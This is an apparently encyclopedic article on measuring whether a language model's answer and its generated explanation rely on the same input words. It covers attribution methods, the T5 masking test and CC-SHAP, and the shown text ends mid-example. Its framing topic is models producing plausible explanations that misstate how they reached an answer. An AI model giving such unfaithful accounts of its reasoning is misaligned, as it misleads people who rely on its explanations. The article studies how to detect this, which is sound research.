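# Feature importance agreement between predicted labels and generated rationales as a measure of explanation faithfulness

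## What are faithful explanations and feature attributions?

Feature importance agreement measures how far a language model's answer and its explanation of that answer depend on the same words of the input. A model can generate a sensible prose explanation for an answer that it reached in some other way, and researchers in natural language processing use the measure to study this known problem. The measure combines two older lines of work, one on what it means for an explanation to be faithful to a model and the other on feature attribution, a family of methods that score each input word by its contribution to an output.

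A question from CoS-E, a dataset of multiple-choice commonsense questions with human-written explanations, illustrates the problem. The question is "While eating a hamburger with friends, what are people trying to do?", and the options are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) trained T5, a text-generating model, to answer such questions and explain its answers. T5 generated the answer "have fun" and the explanation "having fun is the only thing that people are trying to do". The human annotator had written "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time".

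The answer is correct, and either sentence would pass as a reason for it, but neither shows which words of the question led the model to choose "have fun". The model may have relied on "friends", or only on grammar, since "have fun" is the only one of the three options that fits grammatically after "trying to". A model that had learned nothing about hamburgers or friendship could get this question right on grammar alone, and could still have learned to produce a sentence about good times.

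### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which earlier work had often conflated. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output, and plausible to the degree that it convinces people. If T5 had generated the annotator's sentence about hamburgers and good times, the sentence would be plausible regardless of how the model reached its answer, but faithful only if the company of friends had contributed to that answer.

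Models that learn to explain from human examples are especially likely to produce plausible but unfaithful explanations, because training rewards them only for resembling what people write. Wiegreffe and colleagues quote the developers of the self-explaining T5, who conceded that it might simply make up a reasonable-sounding explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real grounds. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here, since an obviously bad one would at least put the judge on guard.

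Asking people to rate explanations therefore does not measure faithfulness. People who understood how the model worked would not need the explanation, and people who do not understand it can only report whether the explanation sounds right. Checking whether explanations improve users' performance does not measure faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust outputs with highlighted content words, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights bear no relation to how the model reached any output. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats this kind of benefit to users as a third property, utility, separate from faithfulness and plausibility.

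Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out most of a network's computation, so there is always some input on which the explanation doesn't match the computation. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore ask for graded measures of how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task or input, rather than a verdict of "faithful" or "not faithful". Feature importance agreement is one attempt at such a measure.

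### Kinds of rationale, and what comes first

An extractive rationale is a subset of the input words, such as "hamburger with friends" marked in the question, while a free-text rationale is a newly written sentence. Extraction works well when the evidence is in the text, as in a film review that contains the word "dreadful", but badly when the text omits the step that needs explaining. In one item from E-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the first sentence describes a child laughing in a swing with a dark-haired woman behind her, and the second has a young mother playing with her daughter. The correct label is "neutral", because the woman need not be a mother or the child her daughter. No selection of words from the two sentences states that reason. Free-text rationales are most needed for tasks like this, and the rest of the discussion concerns them.

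Free-text systems differ in the order in which they produce the label and the rationale. Sun writes these orders as conditional probabilities. The table below follows that notation, where $x$ is the input, $y$ is the label and $z$ is the explanation or reasoning text.

| Arrangement | What comes first | Dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc explanation | Label | $y \sim p(y \mid x)$, then $z \sim p(z \mid x, y)$ |
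| Chain of thought | Reasoning text | $z \sim p(z \mid x)$, then $y \sim p(y \mid x, z)$ |
| Pipeline of two models | Rationale | $z \sim p(z \mid x)$, then $y \sim p(y \mid z)$ |
| Self-rationalising model | One model produces both | $(y, z) \sim p(y, z \mid x)$ |

The order in which a model generates its answer and its explanation limits how the two can be related. A post-hoc explanation comes after the answer, so it cannot have helped produce the answer and can at best describe accurately how the model reached it. A chain of thought comes before the answer and may help cause it, though the model can still base its answer directly on the question instead of on that reasoning. In a strict pipeline, one model writes a rationale and a second model predicts the label from that rationale alone. Researchers call such pipelines faithful by construction, with some reservations.

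Pipelines guarantee faithfulness but can lose accuracy. Wiegreffe and colleagues trained one model to answer CoS-E questions from the human rationale and the answer options, and another that also saw the question. On the version of the dataset with three options, accuracy was 84.8% without the question and 90.4% with it. On the version with five options, it was 68.6% and 80.8%. People write explanations to accompany a question, so a model that never sees the question has an odd and harder task. Pipelines therefore suit this kind of reasoning poorly, and most work on free-text rationales uses self-rationalising models, which perform well but aren't guaranteed to be faithful.

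These arrangements overlap. The self-rationalising T5 writes its label and then its rationale in one continuous output, so it resembles post-hoc explanation in that the label already exists when the rationale begins. Papers also classify the arrangements differently. The survey *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024) groups chains of thought with explanations given after the prediction, while *Are Training Resources Insufficient?* (2021) counts any explanation conditioned on a predicted label as post-hoc. The important distinction for measuring agreement is which text was available to the model when it produced each part.

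### Four ways to score the input

A feature attribution method takes a model's output, expressed as a single number $F(x)$, and assigns a score to each of the $N$ input tokens (words or pieces of words). $F(x)$ might be the probability of "have fun" or its logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. The token scores form the attribution vector. Work on agreement repeatedly uses four families of methods, whose scores have slightly different meanings.

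The simplest uses gradients. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from the observation that in a linear model the size of each weight shows how much the corresponding input matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any particular input a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the output with respect to the input. They applied this to the pixels of images. In text, each token enters the network as an embedding, a vector $x_i$ of several hundred numbers, so the gradient for a token is itself a vector, which a norm then reduces to one score:

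$$a_i = \lVert \nabla_{x_i} F(x) \rVert_1$$

The score measures how sensitive the output is to a very small change in that token's embedding. It has no sign, so a token with a large score could either support the answer or count against it.

Sensitivity at a point is not the same as contribution, as Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show with a function of one variable. It rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and stays flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the gradient method gives $x$ no credit, even though $x$ is the only thing that could have raised the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy, integrated gradients, is to choose a neutral baseline input $x'$ (for text, embeddings of all zeros), move in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, and accumulate the gradients along the way:

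$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so the integral is ½. Multiplying it by the distance travelled, 2, gives a score of 1, which is the full change in the output. In general, the scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference between the model's output on the real input and its output on the baseline. A token's share of this difference is the sum of the scores for the numbers in its embedding.

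LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, needs no access to gradients and treats the model as a black box. It deletes random subsets of words from the input, runs the model on each mutilated version, and fits a linear model to the results. Write $z_i = 1$ if word $i$ is present in a version and 0 if it is missing, and $F(z)$ for the model's output on that version. LIME then chooses the weights $w$ that minimise

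$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\Big(F(z) - w_0 - \sum_{i} w_i z_i\Big)^2 + \Omega(w)$$

where $\pi(z)$ gives more weight to versions close to the original and $\Omega$ penalises complexity, for instance by capping the number of words with non-zero weight. The score $w_i$ is the amount by which the presence of word $i$ raises or lowers the output, according to the best linear approximation in the neighbourhood of this input.

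Ribeiro and colleagues also show that attribution scores can reveal a problem that accuracy does not. They examined a classifier that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. For one post, LIME put much of the weight on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which were left over from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class.

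Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. Here the players are tokens and the payout is the model's output. Let $v(S)$ be the output when only the tokens in the set $S$ are present. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give the standard formula, which in this notation reads

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,N\}\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

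The bracketed term is the amount token $i$ adds to the output when it joins the tokens in $S$. The fraction in front is the share of token orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. A token's Shapley value is therefore the average amount it adds to the output over all orderings.

Two tokens are enough to see it work. Take "hamburger" and "friends", hold the rest of the question fixed, and suppose that the probability of "have fun" is 0.30 with neither word present, 0.40 with "hamburger" alone, 0.60 with "friends" alone and 0.90 with both. (The numbers are invented.) With $N = 2$ both weights equal ½, since 0!·1!/2! and 1!·0!/2! are the same. Then

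$$\phi_{\text{hamburger}} = \tfrac12(0.40 - 0.30) + \tfrac12(0.90 - 0.60) = 0.20$$

$$\phi_{\text{friends}} = \tfrac12(0.60 - 0.30) + \tfrac12(0.90 - 0.40) = 0.40$$

The two scores add up to 0.60, which equals the rise from 0.30 to 0.90. "Hamburger" adds 0.10 by itself but 0.30 when "friends" is already present, and its Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.20.

LIME can give different scores for the same four probabilities. Suppose it uses no penalty and its proximity weights are 1 for the full input, ½ for each version with one word missing and ¼ for the version with both missing. The best-fitting line then scores "hamburger" at about 0.23 and "friends" at about 0.43, which add up to about 0.67, while the true rise is 0.60. Lundberg and Lee prove that one choice of weights makes LIME's regression return the Shapley values exactly. That choice forces the line to fit perfectly when all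 the words are present and when none are, and in this example the scores are 0.20 and 0.40. They also prove that Shapley values are the only additive scores that satisfy three conditions: the scores sum correctly, absent features score zero, and a feature's score never falls when its contribution grows.

That uniqueness depends on accepting those three conditions, and integrated gradients has its own uniqueness proof, based on different conditions. The two methods can disagree, as Sundararajan and colleagues show with a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of zero for both and actual values of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input with value 1, because that input sets the minimum at every point on the path. The Shapley method gives each input half, because neither can raise the minimum above zero without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues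 call the preference between these answers "somewhat subjective", which seems right.

The methods also differ in how much computation they need. A plain gradient takes one backward pass through the network, while Sundararajan and colleagues say integrated gradients takes 20 to 300 gradient calls. Exact Shapley values require the output for every subset of tokens. The hamburger question has twelve words and therefore 4,096 subsets, and each additional word doubles that number. In practice, researchers estimate Shapley values from a sample of subsets.

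### Comparing the answer with its explanation

All four methods can score the inputs to any output that reduces to a number, and a generated sentence can be reduced to a number just as a label can. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, use the log-probability of the whole output, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the input and the tokens before it. With $y$ as the answer and $z_1, \dots, z_T$ as the tokens of the explanation, the two quantities to attribute are

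$$F_{\text{answer}}(x) = \log P(y \mid x), \qquad F_{\text{expl}}(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(z_t \mid x, y, z_{<t})$$

An answer of several tokens becomes a sum in the same way. Attribution then yields two vectors, one for the answer and one for the explanation. Each has one entry for every token of the question, so a function can compare them and give their similarity as a single number. Wiegreffe and colleagues introduced the term feature importance agreement and built the first test for it in a self-rationalising model. By their definition, it holds when the tokens important for predicting the label are also important for generating the rationale, and vice versa.

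The explanation's vector records how much each word in the question affected the explanation's probability, not which words the explanation contains. T5's sentence about having fun mentions neither "hamburger" nor "friends", but removing either word from the question might make that sentence much less probable. Conversely, an explanation could repeat a word from the question that had almost no effect on the answer. Comparing the vectors therefore doesn't require anyone to read the explanation and judge its meaning.

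Suppose the model did choose "have fun" because of grammar, so the answer's vector put its weight on "trying to do". Suppose it also gave the annotator's sentence about hamburgers and good times as its explanation, and the explanation's vector put its weight on "hamburger" and "friends". A reader who believed the explanation would expect a different answer if the people in the question were eating alone at their desks, but the model would still answer "have fun". Admoni and colleagues illustrate the same pattern with a prompt in which the word "NLP" drives the answer while "best" drives the explanation.

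A mismatch of this kind suggests that the model produced the answer and the explanation separately. Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that a large network trained both to label and to imitate human rationales could learn to do both well without sharing information between the two tasks. Its explanations would then not show how it chose its labels. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that an explanation is faithful only if the input tokens contribute similarly to the answer and to the explanation. They present this condition as necessary but not sufficient, so a mismatch is stronger evidence against faithfulness than a match is for it. But this holds only if the attribution scores identify the inputs that the model really used, which is disputed. Some difference between the vectors is also expected, since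 a full sentence has to draw on the question for its wording as well as its reasons, and a two-word answer does not.

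## How did the first test compare labels with rationales?

The first test of feature importance agreement masked the input words that mattered most for one output, either the label or the rationale, and measured how much the other got worse. It did not compute a similarity between two attribution vectors. Wiegreffe and colleagues circulated the test in 2020 and published it in November 2021 at EMNLP, a conference on natural language processing. If T5, the model they tested, relies on the same words for its label and its rationale, then masking the words important for the label should also make the rationale worse, and masking the words important for the rationale should lower label accuracy.

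### From pipelines to a single model

A disappointing result with pipelines led to the test. Wiegreffe and colleagues fine-tuned five models from T5-Base, a 220-million-parameter version of T5, and named each by its inputs and outputs, with I for the task input, R for the rationale and O for the label. The pipeline is I→R followed by R→O, and the self-rationalising model is I→OR. The other two only predict labels, I→O from the input and IR→O from the input and a rationale.

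Even with human rationales, the label predictor scored 5.58 points lower without the input on CoS-E v1.0 (three answer options) and 12.21 points lower on CoS-E v1.11 (five options). On E-SNLI it scored only 1.05 points lower, probably because the dataset's creators told annotators to write self-contained explanations.

The I→R model must generate a rationale before a label is predicted, so it has to infer the label implicitly, even though it is trained without labels. On CoS-E v1.0, the R→O model chose the correct label 62.00% of the time when given the self-rationalising model's rationales and 53.47% when given the I→R model's, both far below its accuracy with human rationales. The complete pipeline was less accurate than the self-rationalising model on all three datasets, despite having twice as many parameters.

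| Label accuracy (%) | E-SNLI | CoS-E v1.0 | CoS-E v1.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline (I→R, then R→O) | 89.11 | 53.47 | 45.45 |
| Self-rationalising model (I→OR) | 90.81 | 64.84 | 55.61 |
| Label only (I→O) | 90.95 | 69.16 | 61.75 |

However, the self-rationalising model's design does not guarantee that its rationale depends on the question in the same way as its label does. Wiegreffe and colleagues wanted to find out whether it did.

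### Scoring and masking the input

For each token it generates, T5 computes a logit. Wiegreffe and colleagues scored the input tokens for each logit with the plain gradient method, using the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries). They then added up these scores over the generated tokens, keeping the label tokens $\mathcal{L}$ apart from the rationale tokens $\mathcal{R}$:

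$$a_i^{\text{label}} = \sum_{k \in \mathcal{L}} \lVert \nabla_{x_i}\, \ell^{(k)} \rVert_1, \qquad a_i^{\text{rationale}} = \sum_{k \in \mathcal{R}} \lVert \nabla_{x_i}\, \ell^{(k)} \rVert_1$$

Here $\ell^{(k)}$ is the logit of the $k$-th generated token and $x_i$ is the embedding of input token $i$. The norm comes before the sum, so an input token's opposite effects on two output tokens add up instead of cancelling. A rationale has more tokens than a label and so produces larger totals, but this doesn't affect the masking, which uses only the ranking of the input tokens.

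T5 receives the options as part of its input. In the hamburger example, the label scores were highest on "have fun", the option T5 chose. The rationale scores were spread more evenly, with peaks on relevant nouns and on verbs such as "trying".

Wiegreffe and colleagues turned the rankings into a test by adapting Remove and Retrain (ROAR), which Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) devised for image classifiers in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. ROAR removes the supposedly important features from every training and test example, trains a new model on what remains, and compares its accuracy with that of a model trained after random removal. It retrains because a model may fail on masked inputs only because it has never seen any. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, the accuracy of an existing classifier fell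 from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a classifier retrained on the damaged photographs still reached 63.53%.

For T5 the procedure ran as follows.

1. Rank the tokens of each input by their label scores and replace the top 10%, 20% or 30% with the mask tokens that T5 saw in pretraining.
2. Fine-tune a new self-rationalising T5 on the masked training set and run it on the masked evaluation set.
3. Repeat both steps with the rationale scores, and again with randomly chosen tokens.
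4. Compare the label accuracy and the rationale quality of the resulting models.

By the paper's count, the inputs average about 14 tokens in CoS-E and 20 in E-SNLI, so masking 10% of an input removes only one or two tokens.

Wiegreffe and colleagues first checked whether each set of scores identified the tokens that were important for its own output. Masking tokens by label scores should reduce label accuracy more than random masking does, and masking by rationale scores should likewise reduce rationale quality more. Otherwise, comparing the scores across outputs would be pointless. They also used this check to choose the L1 norm, which did better than summing the signed entries of the gradient. The agreement test then measured rationale quality after masking by label scores and label accuracy after masking by rationale scores.

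### Putting a number on rationale quality

Label accuracy is easy to compute, but a rationale has no single correct wording. Wiegreffe and colleagues measured its quality by how much it helps another model to find the correct label:

$$\text{quality} = \text{acc}(\text{IR}\rightarrow\text{O}) - \text{acc}(\text{I}\rightarrow\text{O})$$

On CoS-E v1.0, the I→O model was 69.16% accurate. With human rationales added, the IR→O model reached 90.42%, so human rationales scored 21.26. T5's rationales scored −6.21, meaning they lowered accuracy. They also scored below zero on CoS-E v1.11 (−6.06) and E-SNLI (−0.86). When T5 predicts a wrong answer, it tends to generate a rationale supporting that answer, which may lead the IR→O model to predict it too.

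Because the score starts below zero, its curve is hard to interpret. As masking or noise damages the rationales, they become more misleading and the score falls further. Past some point they are gibberish, so the IR→O model relies on the question instead and the score rises back towards zero. The hamburger example shows both stages under heavy noise. At one noise level T5 repeated the word "indigestion", which still suggests a wrong option, and at the next level it produced a string of quotation marks, which doesn't suggest any option.

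Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore used a two-part rule. The curve for the attribution scores should lie below the curve for random masking before either curve has turned, and above it once both have turned. The rule is reasonable, but applying it takes a lot of visual judgment. Each curve has three masking levels plus an unmasked starting point, and a score above the random baseline counts for or against agreement depending on where the reader thinks the curve turned.

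### Results on the three datasets

On CoS-E v1.0, both sets of scores passed the check on their own output, and both crossed comparisons supported agreement. Masking by rationale scores reduced label accuracy more than random masking did, but less than masking by label scores did. Masking by label scores reduced rationale quality more than random masking did, under both parts of the rule.

For CoS-E v1.11 and E-SNLI, Wiegreffe and colleagues report that masking input tokens by their importance to the label also lowered rationale quality more than random masking did. They conclude that T5 shows feature importance agreement on all three datasets. They present the results as plotted curves and don't include a table of differences.

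Wiegreffe and colleagues also ran a test called robustness equivalence. They added Gaussian noise to the trained model's input embeddings instead of masking words, raised the variance in steps from 0 to 35, and recorded how many labels changed and how far rationale quality fell. If noise ruined one output but not the other, that would count against a strong link between them. On CoS-E v1.0, both outputs were stable up to a variance of 15 and broke down from 20. For the hamburger question, T5 still answered "have fun" with a sensible rationale at 15, but at 20 it gave no valid label and the explanation "a hamburger is a hamburger". They drew similar conclusions for the other datasets. This seems weak evidence of a link, because noise strong enough to stop T5 from producing coherent text would ruin both outputs even if they depended on entirely different words.

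They call the two tests together a "necessary sanity check" and say that the properties measured are necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. (Even the necessity is debatable.) On this reading, T5 has avoided one way of failing, but its rationales are only potentially faithful.

### How easy was it to pass?

Agreement is defined in both directions, but the test was looser, since a result "notably different from random" in at least one direction was enough to establish agreement in that direction. Wiegreffe and colleagues did not say how large the difference had to be, and they mention no repeated training runs. Hooker and colleagues, by contrast, trained five models for every setting because retraining gives slightly different models each time. The CoS-E v1.0 evaluation set has 950 questions, so the choice of questions alone gives an accuracy of about 65% a standard error of roughly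 1.5 points, and a small gap between two curves could be due to chance.

The test also can't show whether to believe a particular explanation, because retraining yields one accuracy for all 950 questions. A drop in that accuracy doesn't show for which questions the label and the rationale relied on the same words. In the hamburger example, the two sets of scores have visibly different peaks, even though T5 passed the test on the dataset that includes this question.

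Random masking is also a weak baseline. Many words in a question are "the", "to" or "are", so a ranking that favoured nouns and verbs would probably do more damage than random masking, even if it contained no information about T5. Hooker and colleagues addressed the equivalent problem in images by including an edge filter, which ranks pixels without using the model. Wiegreffe and colleagues had no such control for text.

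A more important omission is a control with two separate models, I→O for labels and I→R for rationales, which share no parameters after fine-tuning. Suppose the I→O model relies on "friends". Masking that word throughout the data would probably also make it harder for a newly trained I→R model to generate a good rationale, since the word is useful for explaining the answer. The pair could then pass the test even though neither model influenced the other's output. Wiegreffe and colleagues had trained both kinds of model but did not report this comparison. Without it, the drop after masking may reflect which words are useful for the two tasks more than how one T5 performs them.

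If the masking covered the answer options, masking by label scores would often have hidden the words that T5 had to generate as its label. This would have made both the label and the rationale worse, for a reason largely unrelated to how the model reasons.

### What ROAR can and cannot show

Some of these problems come from ROAR itself. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that the retrained model is not the model whose attributions are being examined. They argued that if accuracy drops, the removed features were still very likely informative to the original model. If accuracy does not drop, the result is ambiguous, because the features may have been unimportant or other features may have carried the same information.

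Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, illustrate the ambiguity with the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." An attribution method may correctly report that a model relied on "great", but a model retrained without that word can infer the sentiment from "liked", so its accuracy stays high. Their remedy, Recursive ROAR, masks a tenth of the tokens, retrains the model, computes new importance scores on it, and repeats the process with the next tenth. Once "great" is masked, "liked" should rank highest and be masked next. On artificial data with four informative features that duplicate one another, Recursive ROAR, unlike ordinary ROAR, matched the ideal order of removal. On a dataset of long health records, plain gradients looked faithful only under Recursive ROAR.

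Madsen and colleagues also found that the same attribution method can do well on one model and badly on another. They scored each method by the area between its curve and the random curve, as a percentage of the largest area possible, so zero means no better than random. On SNLI, the dataset E-SNLI was made from, plain gradients scored 18.7% for an older recurrent network and 50.7% for RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer. Integrated gradients scored −13.9% and 56.7%, respectively. Wiegreffe and colleagues were therefore right to check gradients on T5 itself instead of relying on results from other models.

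The masks can also give away the label. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a method that marks "bad" as important in negative reviews, so that ROAR masks it there. Any "bad" that remains now stands in a positive review, and a retrained model can learn this and improve. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, analyse the same leak for images. If the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right, a good attribution method removes pixels on the object's side, and a retrained classifier can read the answer from the position of the hole. They separate the contributions with an identity from information theory. With $C$ as the class, $M$ as the mask and $x'$ as the masked input,

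$$\underbrace{I(x';C)}_{\text{what ROAR measures}} = \underbrace{I(C;x' \mid M)}_{\text{information in the features}} + \underbrace{I(C;M)}_{\text{information in the mask}} - \underbrace{I(C;M \mid x')}_{\text{correction}}$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The correction term is zero whenever the mask is fully visible in the masked input, and then all the information in the mask counts towards the result. This happens when a reserved value marks what is missing, as T5's mask tokens do.

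Duplicate information and leaking masks both keep the retrained model's accuracy high, which makes good attributions look worse than they are. Madsen and colleagues argue that leakage can never make a method look more faithful than it is. These two problems could have kept Wiegreffe and colleagues from finding agreement in T5, but can't easily explain why they found it.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, describe an error in the opposite direction. In their proof, the input is two coin flips and the label equals the first. Suppose a model wrongly relies on the second flip. An attribution method that correctly identifies this will remove the second flip, and a retrained model will then predict the label perfectly from the first. If a method instead ignores the model and always removes the first flip, the retrained model can only guess, so that method gets the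 better ROAR score. A method can therefore score well on ROAR by removing whatever predicts the label in the data, whether or not the original model used it.

Song and colleagues also found the effect in practice. Blurring an attribution map cannot add information about the model, but it improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons across three image datasets. On photographs of birds, a retrained model had 28.15% accuracy after the removal of one randomly placed rectangle covering half the image, and 70.99% after the same area was removed as scattered random pixels. The rectangle therefore scored more than 40 points better than the random baseline, although it contained no information about any model. ROAD, a variant proposed by Rong and colleagues, needs no retraining and fills the holes so that the mask is harder to detect, but blurring improved its scores too.

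These results are on images, and words don't blur, but the T5 experiments show a sign of the same problem. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that, on CoS-E v1.0, plain gradients did about as well under ROAR as gradients multiplied by the input. The two methods shared only 17% of the tokens in their top 10%, 24% in their top 20% and 31% in their top 30%. If these figures are fractions of each method's selection, two unrelated rankings would share 10%, 20% and 30% on average. With so little overlap, it is hard to see how both methods could have identified the words that T5 used, yet their ROAR results were similar.

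Retraining also takes a lot of computing time. Three rankings at three masking levels require nine new models per dataset. Most E-SNLI models took about 30 hours to train, so one round on that dataset takes roughly 270 hours on a single graphics processor, for a model with 220 million parameters.

### What the quality score measures

The rationale quality score is a variant of simulatability, which measures how well an explanation helps an observer, either a person or another model, predict a model's output. Ordinary simulatability uses the label the model predicted, even if it is wrong. Wiegreffe and colleagues used the correct label instead because T5 often produced no usable label under heavy noise. One of the researchers compared the score with their own judgement on 60 examples and found 82.5% agreement.

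Because the test uses the correct label, a low score can come from poor rationales or from poor label predictions, as Wiegreffe and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix. For example, a rationale that accurately describes why T5 chose a wrong answer will get a low score, because it leads the IR→O model away from the right one.

This weakens one half of the agreement result. Masking by label scores makes the retrained T5 choose wrong labels more often, as the check on label accuracy had shown. Because T5 generates its rationale after its label, the rationale will tend to justify the wrong label, and the quality score will fall. That would happen even if the masked words affected the rationale only through the label. The fall therefore shows that the rationale is consistent with the label, which is weaker than showing that both rely on the same words. The effect of rationale scores on label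 accuracy is better evidence because it does not involve the quality score.

In *FRAME*, Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022) tested the quality score directly. They used the predicted label itself as the rationale, which should earn a high and steady score however accurate the model is. They then varied the model's accuracy by changing its size, the amount of training data and the number of wrong labels in that data. Of the four scores they compared, the one from Wiegreffe and colleagues was the least stable on all three datasets. It differed by 20 to 28 points between questions the model got right and those it got wrong. But it was the best overall at responding to changes in a rationale's meaning and ignoring changes in wording.

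Explanations that simply state the answer are a separate problem, which Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, call label leakage. T5's sentence about having fun tells an observer to pick "have fun" without giving a reason. Leakage is normal in human explanations as well. Using a T5 model as the observer, Hase and colleagues estimated that about 85% of the human explanations in CoS-E and 97% of those in E-SNLI reveal the label. They do not consider such explanations bad, but they want to measure what an explanation contributes beyond the label. So they divide the explanations into those from which the observer can predict the label without seeing the input ($k = 1$) and those from which it can't ($k = 0$), and compute the benefit in each group:

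$$\text{LAS}_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{group } k}\Big(\mathbb{1}[\hat y_i \mid x_i, z_i] - \mathbb{1}[\hat y_i \mid x_i]\Big), \qquad \text{LAS} = \tfrac12\,(\text{LAS}_0 + \text{LAS}_1)$$

Each indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the observer predicts the model's label $\hat y_i$ correctly from the information after the bar, and 0 otherwise. Suppose that 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise the observer's accuracy by 30 points, while the other ten don't help. The plain average benefit is 27 points, but the adjusted score is 15 because it weights the two groups equally.

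The quality score in the agreement test has no such adjustment, so a drop after masking may mean only that the rationales no longer included the correct option. Chan and colleagues make the same point about simulatability in general, noting that a rationale that just repeats the predicted label is as consistent with that label as any text can be but gives almost no information about how the model arrived at the label.

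## How is agreement computed for a single language-model answer?

Parcalabescu and Frank introduced CC-SHAP, which measures agreement between one answer and its explanation. It is the cosine similarity between the answer's attribution vector and the explanation's, both computed on the model that generated them. Unlike the T5 test, it needs no retraining and no judgement of the explanation's quality. They describe it as a measure of self-consistency between a model's answer and its explanation, and do not claim that it measures faithfulness.

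### From Shapley values to one score

One example comes from ComVE, a dataset of paired statements in which the model has to pick the one that goes against common sense. The statements are (A) "Lobsters live in the ocean" and (B) "Lobsters live in the mountains". The 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 picks (B). When a second prompt asks why, the model explains that lobsters are marine animals.

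CC-SHAP scores such a pair in four steps.

1. For each output token $t$, estimate the Shapley value $\phi_j^t$ of each input token $j$, with the model's output for token $t$ (for instance its probability) as the payout.
2. Keep only the values for the $N$ tokens of the original question, and divide each by the sum of their absolute values.
3. Average these ratios over the $T$ tokens of the output. An answer such as "B" may need no averaging, but an explanation can have a hundred tokens or more.
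4. Take the cosine similarity between the answer's averaged vector, $c^A$, and the explanation's, $c^E$.

In symbols,

$$r_j^t = \frac{\phi_j^t}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\phi_i^t|}, \qquad c_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_j^t, \qquad \text{CC-SHAP} = \frac{\sum_{j} c_j^A\, c_j^E}{\lVert c^A \rVert_2\, \lVert c^E \rVert_2}$$

The score is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A score of zero is harder to interpret, because if every token contributes positively to both outputs, the cosine is above zero however different the two vectors are.

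A 60-token prompt has about $10^{18}$ subsets, so CC-SHAP randomly samples only $2p+1$ masked versions of a prompt of $p$ tokens, or 121 here. Each Shapley value is therefore a rough estimate. Parcalabescu and Frank repeated their ComVE experiment three times with seven models and found very little variation in CC-SHAP, but they compared averages over 100 examples, and scores for single examples could vary more.

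The division in step 2 puts the output tokens on a common scale. Masking a word can lower a token's probability by 0.5 if that probability was 0.9, but not if it was 0.1. Negative contributions stay negative after the division.

Taking ratios also cancels an apparent error in the paper. The printed Shapley formula has $(N-1)!$ where the standard one has $N!$, which makes every value $N$ times too large. In the two-word example with invented probabilities, "hamburger" and "friends" would score 0.40 and 0.80 instead of 0.20 and 0.40, and the scores would no longer add up to the rise in the output. The ratios would still be one third and two thirds, so CC-SHAP does not change.

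Parcalabescu and Frank present CC-SHAP as a measure that needs no edits to the input, unlike tests that insert a word and check whether the answer changes. Estimating Shapley values still requires running the model on masked prompts, but CC-SHAP does not require writing special edits for each dataset or judging whether the explanation mentions an inserted word.

Parcalabescu and Frank use the same formulas for post-hoc explanations, like the one about lobsters, and for chains of thought. In both cases they compare how the question's tokens contribute to the explanation and to the answer.

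With a chain of thought, however, the formulas don't specify which answer to attribute. One option is to attribute the answer that follows the reasoning, masking the question while keeping the reasoning in place. The answer's vector then measures only what the question contributes beyond the reasoning, which may be very little if the model copies its answer from the last line of the reasoning. The other option is to attribute the answer that the model gives directly, without reasoning, but the score then compares the reasoning with an answer that the reasoning did not produce.

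### A worked example

Suppose CC-SHAP produced the following ratios for five words of the hamburger question, with "have fun" as the answer. The numbers are invented, and the absolute values in each column add up to 1.

| Question word | Answer | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| friends | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| hamburger | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| eating | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| trying | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| while | 0.00 | 0.05 |

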